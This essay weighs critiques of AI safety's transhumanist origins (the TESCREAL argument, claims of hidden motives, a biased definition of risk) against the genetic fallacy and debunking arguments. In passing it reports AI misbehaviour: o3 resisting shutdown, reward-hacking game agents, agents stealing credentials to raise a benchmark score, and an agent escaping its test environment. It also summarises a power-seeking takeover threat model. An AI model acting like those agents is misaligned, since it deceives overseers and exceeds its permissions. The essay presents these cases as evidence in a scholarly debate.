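The last row covers most of what safety researchers do today. On the day OpenAI made its promise, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Landymore reports that he wanted the time mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Yudkowsky would think these measures far too little, but they serve his aim. They also serve the aim of a utilitarian who hopes to fill the galaxy with happy minds, because a stolen or misaligned model could ruin that future too. Even the transhumanists who argued with Yudkowsky in January wanted several layers of imperfect safeguards.

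These people would disagree much more if safety research succeeded. Once researchers could show that a superintelligence would reliably do what people wanted, Alexander would presumably want to build it. Altman's proposal would let companies move on to the next limit. Campaigners who want AI to remain a tool would still oppose building it, which would put them in conflict with many of the safety researchers who are now their allies.

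## What do critics conclude from the lineage, and how are they answered?

Some critics think AI safety's transhumanist ancestry counts against the field, but they draw different conclusions. The ancestry might show only where some ideas came from, or it might also show a bias in what researchers study, a motive they would rather hide, or mistaken beliefs about AI. The critics have good evidence of a historical link and fairly good evidence of bias. Their evidence of hidden motives is much weaker, and none of them shows that very capable AI would be safe.

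### The eugenics argument

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres began working together in late 2022 and published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in 2024. Torres coined the acronym because their drafts kept listing every movement each person belonged to. Two of the seven movements are less familiar. Singularitarianism is the version of transhumanism most focused on the singularity. Cosmism, in Ben Goertzel's modern form, is the hope that intelligent beings will spread through space and re-engineer the universe.

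Going by Jaiswal's summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Eugenicists of the early twentieth century tried to improve humanity by influencing who had children.
2. Some of them developed transhumanism, which aims to go beyond humanity altogether.
3. The other six ideologies have close links to transhumanism. They share many of its members, its hopes of paradise and fears of apocalypse, and the old eugenicists' prejudices, especially about intelligence.
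4. People with these beliefs drive the race to AGI and pay for much of it.
5. The race therefore continues the eugenic tradition and harms the kinds of people whom eugenicists harmed.

Julian Huxley is the best evidence that eugenicists developed transhumanism. He was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to Globaia, which publishes a popular guide to the paper. He took the post two years after his essay "Transhumanism" appeared, and had lectured to the society on eugenics as early as 1936. But not all early writers on human enhancement agreed with him. J. B. S. Haldane, whose *Daedalus* predicted artificial wombs, attacked compulsory sterilisation in *Heredity and Politics* (1938).

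In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a Truthdig conversation with Torres, Gebru says she was surprised by how direct the link to eugenics was. Torres adds that transhumanism is uncontroversially a form of "liberal eugenics", in which people choose enhancements freely. That is true if "eugenics" means any attempt to improve human traits. But most people condemn eugenics because of what governments did in its name, such as the American state laws under which doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people. Much of the argument's force therefore comes from this history of coercion, which the broad definition doesn't require. Torres tries to connect the two by predicting that liberal eugenics would restrict freedom in practice. That prediction may be right, but Huxley's career can't settle it.

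The evidence of prejudice is more recent. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a 1996 email to the Extropians' list in which he used a racial slur and wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people. He called the email disgusting and repudiated it. Torres also reports that several leading longtermists have cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, with approval, and Gebru says the same of effective altruists more widely.

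These examples show that some prominent people have held such views. Gebru and Torres also claim that the prejudices are widespread, and Torres says that "once you start looking for them, they show up everywhere". Searching for bad examples can't show how common such prejudices are, or whether they are more common than among other academics and engineers. *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on the paper to argue that the humanity AI safety promises to save does not really include Black people. Readers can test that claim without relying on history, by looking at which harms researchers study. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's survey gives it some support, since safety researchers wrote little about people who can't appeal an automated decision.

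The claim that these beliefs drive the race is partly right, since DeepMind and OpenAI both owed something to Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Torres goes further and says that nobody can explain the race without mentioning all seven ideologies, but Cosmism seems unnecessary to the explanation. Gebru had not heard of it until she read Goertzel's book on AGI while working on the paper, and Goertzel published his *Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010, about eight years after Shane Legg suggested the name "AGI" to him. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres accepts that companies want AGI for profit too.

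The paper also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the history. Its abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, points out that engineers can test a system built for a particular purpose but not one whose purpose nobody has defined. A hospital can test an X-ray-reading program on images whose diagnoses it already knows, but nobody can draw up a similar set of test cases for a program that is supposed to do everything. This is a good argument about safety, and campaigners who want powerful AI tools but no AGI could use it unchanged.

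### Shared premises or a shared creed?

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, replies that people can share the premises of a debate without sharing a creed. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both think that human minds aren't special and that AI will largely determine the future, but Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while Andreessen thinks that delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Brennan says a medieval peasant would likewise notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in voting and equal laws. Brennan allows that the acronym helps outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley leave unspoken, but objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all, when an effective altruist, for example, may worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman.

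Torres answers Brennan in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*. Torres denies that the seven groups are identical but calls their quarrels a "narcissism of small differences". Yudkowsky and the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon both hope that posthumans or their machines will spread across the galaxy. Torres writes that on a map of ideologies six feet wide, the two men would be in almost the same place, and Gebru and Torres would be more than five feet away.

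Whether the difference between Yudkowsky and Verdon is small depends on the purpose of the classification. A historian of utopias might well group them together, but they would give opposite advice to a government deciding whether to permit a large training run.

Torres also narrows the label to people who think that posthumans ought to exist. This answers much of Brennan's objection, but it leaves out every safety researcher who wants AI to remain a tool, and nobody knows how many of them there are. Torres says that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, while a reader commenting on the article guessed that fewer than 20 per cent of tech employees are, and neither cites a survey.

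The ideas in the bundle didn't all appear at the same time. In an interview published by Mindplex, a former editor of the transhumanist magazine *h+* told Torres that between 2007 and 2010 he rarely came across the idea of sacrificing living people for imaginary future ones, and that people mostly talked about longer lives and other enhancements. Torres said that sounded right.

James Hughes, the former director of the World Transhumanist Association, and the researcher Eli Sennesh attacked the acronym in a 2023 article, suggesting it amounted to a conspiracy theory. Torres replies that they wrote before the paper came out and relied on a few social media posts. The word "conspiracy" seems wrong, because Gebru and Torres describe influence that was mostly open. But Torres puts a libertarian transhumanism at the core of the bundle, which is hard to square with the fact that Hughes, a social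 democrat, ran the movement's main organisation for years. Hughes and Sennesh were still disputing the acronym on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), where they also discussed what a less "bourgeois" futurism might look like.

Another reply, posted on the effective altruists' forum as *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, applies the critics' method to their own views by tracing their complaints about secular apocalypses to Christian and political arguments of the early and mid twentieth century.

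Someone who accepted all five steps would know a historical fact about the people building AGI and have a reason to check the products those people make for prejudice, but would still not know whether an AI could escape its owners' control.

### Effective altruism as a Trojan horse

Mollie Gleiberman makes an accusation about motives. Her 2023 working paper argues roughly as follows:

1. By about 2002 transhumanists wanted to be respectable, and Hughes advised them to stress safety, fairness and the need for government action.
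2. They began to present their projects as charity, either because the new technologies would save lives or because somebody had to prevent a catastrophe.
3. Effective altruists who favour longtermism now pursue much the same goals as the Extropians did.
4. People who admit the dangers of their own project make it harder for anyone else to attack it.
5. Effective altruism is therefore a "Trojan horse for transhumanism", and talk of safety helps its leaders to get dangerous technologies built.

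Her evidence of continuity is good. She finds prediction markets both in lists of the Extropians' goals and among the projects that the FTX Future Fund wanted to support in 2022. In 2002 the Singularity Institute promised donors the most good for a given sum, as effective altruists would several years later. Toby Ord had also defended human enhancement before he helped found effective altruism. In a 2006 paper, he and Bostrom argued that people who think it would be bad to raise human intelligence, and also bad to lower it, should explain why the present level happens to be the best one.

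The documents give less support to the claim that anyone was hiding something. Hughes did tell transhumanists to abandon their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots", and said this would win public support. But he was a social democrat, so he was recommending what he believed. The Singularity Institute's appeal to donors named the singularity outright. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns to cure ageing, was just as open. According to Gleiberman, de Grey argued in 2006 that ageing kills over 100,000 people a day and that curing it should come before feeding the starving.

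The dates also count against her argument. Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, the year before Hughes gave his advice, so the advice can't explain why he took up safety. Effective altruism also had origins outside transhumanism. Peter Singer had argued since 1972 that rich people should give far more to the poor, and two former hedge-fund employees founded GiveWell in 2007 to find the charities that saved the most lives for the money. GiveWell still directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to causes such as malaria prevention, which would be hard to explain if transhumanists had built effective altruism as a disguise.

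Gleiberman calls the defensive use of safety talk "inoculation", a term she takes from the scholar Vincent Mosco. A vaccine contains a weakened dose, so the term fits a company that admits only minor faults, such as its chatbot's occasional mistakes. It fits MIRI less well, because MIRI's staff say that the technology will probably kill everybody and that governments should forbid it.

She could answer, as Torres does, that Yudkowsky has never given up the project, because he wants AI halted only until somebody can align it. That is true of Yudkowsky, but some of the people asking for a ban don't want superintelligence at any date. And if transhumanists are promoting AI when they advertise it, urge caution about it or try to ban it, then nothing they could do would count as evidence against the theory.

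The theory fits AI companies better, since they both issue the warnings and sell the product. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on the website of Gebru's institute, accuses the movement to build AGI of using the language of safety to "evade accountability". Wallens (2026), in *Red Lines*, goes further, suggesting that warnings of a rogue AI conceal reactionary aims. Wallens groups former employees who became whistleblowers with the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, but their incentives differ. A chief executive who calls a product dangerously powerful may also be advertising it, while an employee who resigns to give the same warning usually gives up a high salary.

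Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, makes a more reasonable complaint, which doesn't depend on anyone having a hidden motive. She objects that many people now treat forecasts about AGI as settled fact while politely ignoring the stranger beliefs behind them. Officials ought to hear about those beliefs, but they also need an accurate account of the forecasts. Maréchal describes AGI as "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent", whereas Mark Gubrud, who first used the term, said that such a system need not even be conscious.

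If Gleiberman were right, she would have exposed a bad motive among effective altruism's leaders, and readers would have good reason to check the leaders' evidence more carefully. But much of that evidence now comes from experiments that others can repeat.

### A definition that favours some risks

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, do not accuse anyone of hiding anything. They are researchers on existential risk themselves, and they think that a "techno-utopian approach" has shaped the field through its central definition. They argue:

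1. The usual definitions of existential risk refer to the loss of future value or potential, as well as to extinction.
2. In practice researchers measure that value by combining transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism.
3. Few people hold all three views.
4. A researcher's values affect which risks look important and which remedies look acceptable.
5. The field is therefore likely to study the wrong risks, or recommend dangerous remedies, by the standards of most of the people it claims to protect.

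Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential catastrophe is broad enough to include humanity never reaching "technological maturity", meaning close to the greatest possible economic productivity and control over nature. If people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology, Bostrom would put that in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp reasonably doubt that many people would agree.

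Cremer and Kemp's figures on how unusual these values are need some care. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and only some of those would be total utilitarians. But only about 26 per cent accepted the main rival view, that people have duties whatever the results, so no moral theory would count as common by this measure. Cremer and Kemp also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of whom were men. It shows that transhumanists were an unusual group, but is weak evidence about today's safety researchers.

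The choice of values can skew priorities. Suppose, for example, that one danger has a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people, and another has a 10 per cent chance of killing a tenth of them, after which humanity recovers.

| Who counts | 1% chance of killing everyone | 10% chance of killing a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 80 million expected deaths | 80 million expected deaths |
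| Also 10^16 future people | About 100 trillion lives lost | Still about 80 million |

Someone who counts only living people should worry equally about both, while someone who counts future people should care over a million times more about the first and might decide that the second hardly matters. That ratio uses a low estimate of 10^16 future people, which Cremer and Kemp quote from Jason Matheny and which assumes that people never leave the Earth. So the bias is real, but it comes from counting possible future people as if they already existed, which doesn't require transhumanism.

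Cremer and Kemp also think that researchers neglect climate change because they look for a single event that could kill everyone. Such researchers might miss a chain of events, such as a drought that causes a war, which then interrupts food supplies in poor countries. This is a good point about method, but the definition of existential catastrophe doesn't explain why AI ranks above climate change. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord used the same definition for both and estimated the chance of such a catastrophe within a century at one in ten for AI and one in a thousand for climate change. The hundredfold gap comes entirely from those estimates. Brennan argues that a longtermist convinced that climate change was the greater danger would support drastic measures against it, perhaps even a temporary ban on aeroplanes.

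Cremer and Kemp's better objection is therefore to the probabilities. They complain that Ord's estimate for AI relied on a survey of machine-learning researchers, and that people give speculative dangers too much weight because nobody can rule them out. Experiments on capable models have since made some of those dangers less speculative, but nobody has similar evidence for the last step, from an AI that steals passwords to human extinction.

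*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) records a related charge from AI ethics researchers. Rich people rarely suffer when an algorithm wrongly denies someone a loan or a job, so extinction may be the first harm from AI they can imagine happening to them. This could well explain some of the field's priorities. It would also explain why poor people might sensibly put other things first.

The obvious reply is to define the risk without assuming a utopia. A researcher can study human extinction, or disasters that would kill at least a tenth of the world's population, without deciding what humanity is for. Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* lists malicious use, accidents, competition that weakens safety standards, and loss of control over AI systems, all of which would be bad even for people who want nothing to change.

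Cremer and Kemp similarly propose that scientists study how likely extinction and other catastrophes are, while philosophers and the public debate what would make the future good. Ord has suggested making humanity safe first and working out its potential afterwards, in what he calls the "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp object that people need some idea of humanity's potential to tell which events would destroy it. Extinction clearly would, because it would end every future that anyone might want. It is harder to decide whether a worldwide surveillance system would. Bostrom has considered one as a way to stop small groups from using catastrophic technologies, but many people would count the system itself as a catastrophe.

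Their argument shows a bias in how the field has chosen its problems, but they acknowledge that an unrepresentative view can still be correct. They also don't think that changing the definition would make AI harmless. They call building advanced AI particularly risky and criticise Ord for recommending alignment research instead of a delay. Many safety advocates have since moved towards their position on delay.

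### Did alignment mean utopia?

Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, makes the most sweeping claim, that the traditional aims of AI safety are "broadly pro-extinctionist". Torres gets there from definitions:

1. An existential catastrophe is anything that prevents a cosmic posthuman utopia.
2. Alignment means ensuring that a superintelligence doesn't cause an existential catastrophe.
3. An aligned superintelligence is therefore one that brings about the utopia.
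4. Posthumans would replace human beings in that utopia, so people who work on alignment are working towards the end of our species.

Torres knows the field well, having belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019. *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026) cites a 2023 ranking that put Torres sixth among the most prolific writers on existential risk. Some early documents also fit this reading. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, notes that the Singularity Institute justified its mission by pointing to the enormous good that advanced AI could do. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to offer everyone a chance to upload their minds.

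But Bostrom's wording is weaker than Torres's paraphrase. His 2002 definition covers outcomes that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life, so a merely imperfect future wouldn't qualify. He later wrote that permanently ruling out any posthuman transformation "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". This claim is controversial, but it concerns losing the option, so people who could become posthuman and chose not to would have lost nothing by this standard.

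The third step doesn't follow either. An AI could avoid destroying humanity's prospects without doing anything to bring about a utopia, for example if it only translated documents.

Alignment has not usually meant what Torres says, either. In 2004 Yudkowsky wanted an AI to do what people would choose on reflection, even if they chose to remain human. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who helped to popularise "value alignment" about ten years later, was asking how to give machines objectives that match what people want. Yudkowsky has also used "alignment" more loosely, to mean whatever would make a powerful AI turn out well. This comes close to Torres's meaning for someone who thinks that only a posthuman future would be good. Most researchers now mean that a system does what its designers or users intend, which could include helping Torres to write against posthumanism.

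Torres has shown what some founders hoped alignment would make possible, but not what the word meant or what people who use it today want. Torres has elsewhere contrasted earlier eugenicists, who favoured certain groups within the species, with transhumanists, who want to leave the species behind, but a researcher who stops a chatbot from lying to its users isn't doing either.

Torres and the people in this argument also agree on more than its conclusion suggests. Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation and, according to Brennan, supports a possibly permanent moratorium on AI research. Brennan asks how anyone could enforce it without threatening force, which Torres criticises Yudkowsky for proposing. But if somebody solved alignment, Yudkowsky would want to build a superintelligence and Torres would still want to stop him.

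## Can the origin of a concern count against it?

A belief's origin can be a good reason to hold it less firmly, though it doesn't settle whether the belief is true. AI safety's transhumanist origins give little reason to doubt that advanced AI could escape human control, because researchers can now test much of that claim. They give more reason to doubt that this danger deserves priority over other harms, and most reason to doubt that a posthuman future is worth having.

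### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is treating where a belief came from as if that settled whether it is true. Ernest Nagel and Morris Cohen coined the term in 1934, according to Srinivasan's *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019), but the temptation is much older. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes remarked that if horses could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses. He was suggesting that the Greeks pictured their gods with human bodies only because they had human bodies themselves. Even if he was right, the gods could still look human.

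In a 1938 book, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how someone discovers a theory from how anyone justifies it. He seems to have had a personal reason, since the Nazis condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his, and he wrote the book in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin. By his distinction, Julian Huxley's eugenics is part of how people discovered transhumanism, and doesn't settle how good any argument about AI is.

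Still, people sometimes sensibly change their minds when they learn where a belief came from. Someone who reads 20 degrees on a thermometer and then finds that the needle is stuck has lost their reason for thinking the room is at 20 degrees, though it may be.

### When an origin does matter

Philosophers call an argument of this kind a debunking argument. Its general form is:

1. Somebody holds a belief because of a certain process.
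2. That process would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. The person has no other good evidence for it.
4. The person should therefore become less confident.

Confidence should fall to roughly what it would have been without the process, which need not be zero. Critics of AI safety have mostly argued for the first step, by showing who learned what from whom. But a concern's origin counts against it only if the second and third steps are also true.

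*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) illustrates the second step with an imaginary experiment. A woman watches a short video and then reads some data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. The data convince her, and she buys her grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters tell her that half the videos contained hidden images that made viewers misread the data, so there is a 50 per cent chance that she misread them. She can't argue that her video must have been free of hidden images because pet therapy works, since that assumes the belief in question. The experimenters might have been influenced by hidden images too, but they have no evidence of it and needn't worry. Vavova concludes that people should lose confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken.

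Roger White had been more doubtful in "You Just Believe That Because…" (2010). He discussed the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that people trained at Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction about language, while those trained at Harvard tended to reject it. White thought this should trouble Cohen, if at all, only because equally able people disagreed with him. He also warned that if people needed independent proof of their own reliability before trusting their reasoning, they could hardly believe anything. Vavova's rule avoids that problem because it applies only when there is positive evidence of error. On disagreement, she replies that if a dictator brainwashed everybody, their beliefs would be suspect even though nobody disagreed.

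By Vavova's rule, a critic needs evidence that people who grew up on science fiction tend to get this sort of question wrong. It isn't enough to show that a safety researcher would have thought differently without that childhood. Some evidence of this kind exists, because the Extropians' forecasts of nanotechnology and uploading were badly wrong. That is a good independent reason to distrust dates that come from the same circle.

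Srinivasan doubts that debunking arguments can work as proofs. She imagines a critic telling her that she is a feminist only because of her education, and that her method is to believe what she was taught. She would reply that her method is to reflect on women's experiences. Each describes the method in a way that already assumes who is right, and Srinivasan thinks there is no neutral description to appeal to. A critic could likewise say that a safety researcher believes whatever LessWrong believes, while the researcher claims to have followed an argument and checked it. In this case, though, outsiders can sometimes tell who is right by watching how researchers respond to unwelcome evidence. For example, the researchers at Google DeepMind who traced o3's resistance to shutdown to unclear instructions were plainly doing more than repeating what their community expected.

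### Control, priority and the posthuman future

The claim that AI could escape human control is the least weakened by its origins, because it has independent support. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, divide the case into four questions: why AI systems would seek power, how they could get it, why that would be catastrophic, and why anybody would release such systems. None of their answers depends on machines being conscious or posthumans being worth creating. AI systems might gain power by being far more capable than people, or through sheer numbers, since software is easy to copy. People might also hand power over for convenience, as an army would if it let software control its drones.

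Other researchers can repeat some of the supporting experiments. One program, trained on a boat-racing game that awarded points along the way, steered in circles to collect the same points repeatedly instead of trying to win. Another learned to gather apples and to pick up shields against monsters, and it kept collecting shields when researchers moved it to a place without monsters. These programs were harmless, but they show that a system can learn to pursue something its designers didn't intend. The agents that stole credentials to raise a benchmark score have since shown the same thing on a more alarming scale. Somebody who had never heard of Bostrom could start to worry after learning about these cases.

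Transhumanism also seems unlikely to make people believe in the danger regardless of the evidence, since two of the objectors Bales and colleagues discuss came out of transhumanist circles. Ben Goertzel thinks the argument that AI will seek power appeals to people because they imagine machines as human. Eric Drexler argues that engineers can build advanced AI without giving it goals of its own.

However, the evidence doesn't cover the whole claim. Bales and colleagues point out that an argument about what most possible goals would lead a machine to do may not apply to the goals that companies train into their systems. And no one can safely test whether an escaped AI would go on to cause a catastrophe. People still rely on judgement for that part, so the origin of the judgement matters more there.

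Whether this danger deserves priority over other harms depends on values as well as facts. Brennan thinks the dispute is really about facts. On this account, people who expect AI to threaten extinction within thirty years worry about AI, while those who don't expect this worry more about climate change. One way to check is to count only people alive now. A 5 per cent chance of killing all eight billion of them amounts to 400 million expected deaths, which would justify a high priority on almost any view, provided somebody could do something about it. A chance of one in 100,000 amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, about as many as malaria causes in seven weeks. Anyone who accepted the lower figure and still put AI first would have to be counting future people, perhaps in the enormous numbers that Bostrom derived from space settlement and digital minds.

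Brennan is right that most worried people have something much closer to the higher figure in mind. But people arrive at a figure like 5 per cent by weighing arguments rather than by experiment, often alongside others who have read the same books. This seems to be what Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls a gray case, in which learning about a belief's origins is worrying but doesn't justify giving the belief up. Yarandi argues that the believer then has a practical reason to do something about the worry. A safety funder could, for example, pay people from quite different backgrounds to make their own estimates, and publish them even if they were very low.

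The claim that a posthuman future is worth having has the least independent support. Researchers could find out whether people with longer lives or better memories were happier, but not whether it would be good for humanity to become something else. Many of the claim's most confident supporters joined transhumanist groups because the idea already appealed to them, so their agreement is weak evidence. They have arguments too, but even Bostrom and Toby Ord's challenge to people who oppose any change in human intelligence falls well short of showing that posthuman lives would be better.

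Lower confidence in that future doesn't justify confidence in the opposite view. Religion, habit and evolution have all encouraged people to value human nature as it is, and none of them is an obviously reliable guide to what is good. A transhumanist could also use a defence that Srinivasan describes and say that what is good is whatever people would value after careful reflection, so there is no separate truth for transhumanists to have missed. But then a person who reflected carefully and preferred to stay human wouldn't be missing anything either, and a transhumanist could hardly tell that person that humanity's potential is posthuman.

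### Three experts or one book

Ballantyne (2015) observes in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* that most of what people believe comes from what others tell them. Because few people can check the case for AI risk in detail, many judge it by the number of experts who accept it. How strongly the experts' agreement supports the case depends on how they came to agree.

Suppose a reader is at first 5 per cent confident that AI will escape human control, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose too that a typical expert would accept the claim 60 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. An expert's agreement is then three times as likely if the claim is true, so it triples the odds. If three experts reach the view independently, the odds become 27 to 19, or about 59 per cent.

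If all three learned the view from one book and believed it without checking, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the opinion of the book's author. The odds rise only once, to 3 to 19, a probability of about 14 per cent, and would stay there however many more people read the book and believed it. Real experts usually fall somewhere between copying and independent judgement, because they read a book and then check parts of it. Dissent is evidence too, because on the same assumptions an expert would reject a true claim 40 per cent of the time and a false one 80 per cent of the time. Each independent rejection therefore halves the odds.

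| Three experts | Odds multiplied by | Reader's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All agree, independently | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 59% |
| All agree, but two relied partly on the other | 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 6.75 | 26% |
| Two agree and one disagrees, independently | 3 × 3 × 0.5 = 4.5 | 19% |
| All agree because they believed one book | 3 | 14% |

People who defend AI safety against criticism of its transhumanist origins often point to I. J. Good, Norbert Wiener, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Four independent experts would raise the reader's confidence from 5 per cent to 81 per cent, but two would raise it only to 32 per cent, so it matters how independent these four were.

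Good and Wiener owed nothing to organised transhumanism, which did not exist when Good first wrote about the danger in 1959, six years before his better-known paper, or when Wiener published his warning in 1960. They were less independent of older writers. Good had worked with Alan Turing, who had given a similar warning, and both Turing and Wiener mentioned Samuel Butler. Neither Good nor Wiener had seen a machine remotely as capable as today's, so their agreement may deserve a multiplier smaller than 3.

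Hinton and Bengio took up the subject after the transhumanists' arguments had been in print for years, and Hinton had discussed the risks with Bostrom. When Hinton explains why a capable machine might try to take over, he often says that more control would help with almost any goal, which is Steve Omohundro's argument, and Bengio has reasoned in a similar way. But hearing the arguments wasn't enough to make either of them change course. They did so after seeing what language models could do, and Hinton also had his own argument, that copies of a network can easily share what they learn. A concern is harder to debunk when it comes from people who held out until the evidence changed than when it comes from a student convinced by the first book on the subject.

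Hinton and Bengio are less independent of each other, since they spent decades on the same methods and were alarmed by the same models. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, knew those methods just as well and has dismissed the danger, so anyone who counts their opinions should count his too. The four names are probably worth about two or three independent experts, before subtracting for LeCun and others who disagree.

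### The choice of questions

A field can get every answer right and still give a misleading picture, because someone has to choose what it studies. Suppose that 90 studies look for AI systems that deceive their makers, and 18 find a case. Another 10 look for software that wrongly refuses people benefits, and 5 find a case. Half the studies of refusals found a problem, compared with a fifth of the studies of deception. Yet even if all 23 findings are sound, readers will hear about deception more than three times as often as about wrongful refusals.

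Cremer and Kemp object to the search for a single event that could kill everybody. They give the example of Ord's *The Precipice*, which concentrates on supervolcanoes, although a smaller eruption might also be catastrophic if it damaged infrastructure that many other systems depend on. They would rather ask how much any given event or process adds to the overall chance of extinction.

Transhumanists and their successors have similarly influenced which questions about AI get studied. They wanted to know whether a machine would copy itself or resist correction, and were much less interested in whether someone refused a loan by a machine could appeal. Although this is no reason to disbelieve their findings, it is a reason to be careful about treating the number of alarming papers as a measure of how large each danger is, and to fund some research by people who would ask about other things.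 Researchers in AI ethics, for their part, tend to overlook self-improving systems.

### The same test for the other side

The critics' beliefs have causes as well. Brennan calls the subject a personal issue for Émile Torres, a former longtermist. Someone who has left a movement may know its weaknesses well, and may also want to justify leaving. Yudkowsky also changed sides, having once campaigned to hasten superintelligence. Critics who work in AI ethics compete with safety researchers for officials' attention, so they gain if officials see the risk of extinction as a fantasy. None of this shows that the critics are wrong, just as Huxley's support for eugenics doesn't show that AI is safe.

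People in the AI industry who dismiss the danger have more obvious interests. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, lists their salaries, reputations and stock options, and compares these people to the tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. He also cites the researcher Seth Baum, who suggests that people may resist the idea of superintelligence because it threatens their self-worth. The tobacco comparison has some force under Vavova's rule, because the record of other industries is evidence of error that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of AI.

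But Yampolskiy is a safety researcher himself, and much of his list applies to his own side, since safety researchers' grants and standing depend on people believing that AI is dangerous. He appeals to a broad consensus in the AI safety community and beyond, and likens some of those who reject it to people who deny climate change. The comparison is unfair, because people can become climate scientists without already believing that the climate is warming, whereas many people enter AI safety because they already fear AI, so they were likely to agree from the start. He also mentions a 2009 panel of AI experts that was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. Its members had a professional interest in not alarming the public, but they also knew far more about AI than most of the people who were then alarmed.

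Srinivasan suggests that people who study where ideas come from ask a different question, about what the ideas do and whose power they help to maintain. She discusses the historian Samuel Moyn, who argues that talk of human rights helped to make Western intervention in other countries look legitimate. A critic could say that warnings about AI help a few companies to present themselves as the only ones responsible enough to build it. That might be true even if the warnings were correct, and the sensible response would then be to change who controls the technology. The belief that AI is harmless is equally useful to investors who want no rules.

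People with a stake in the answer can still provide evidence, but its strength depends on how likely they would be to say the same thing if it were false. If a chief executive would call a product safe 95 per cent of the time when it was safe and 90 per cent of the time when it wasn't, the assurance multiplies the odds of safety by only about 1.06. A campaign group's warning is similarly weak evidence if the group would announce a danger almost whatever it found. Both are more believable when they speak against their own interests, as OpenAI did when it admitted that an agent had escaped from its test environment.
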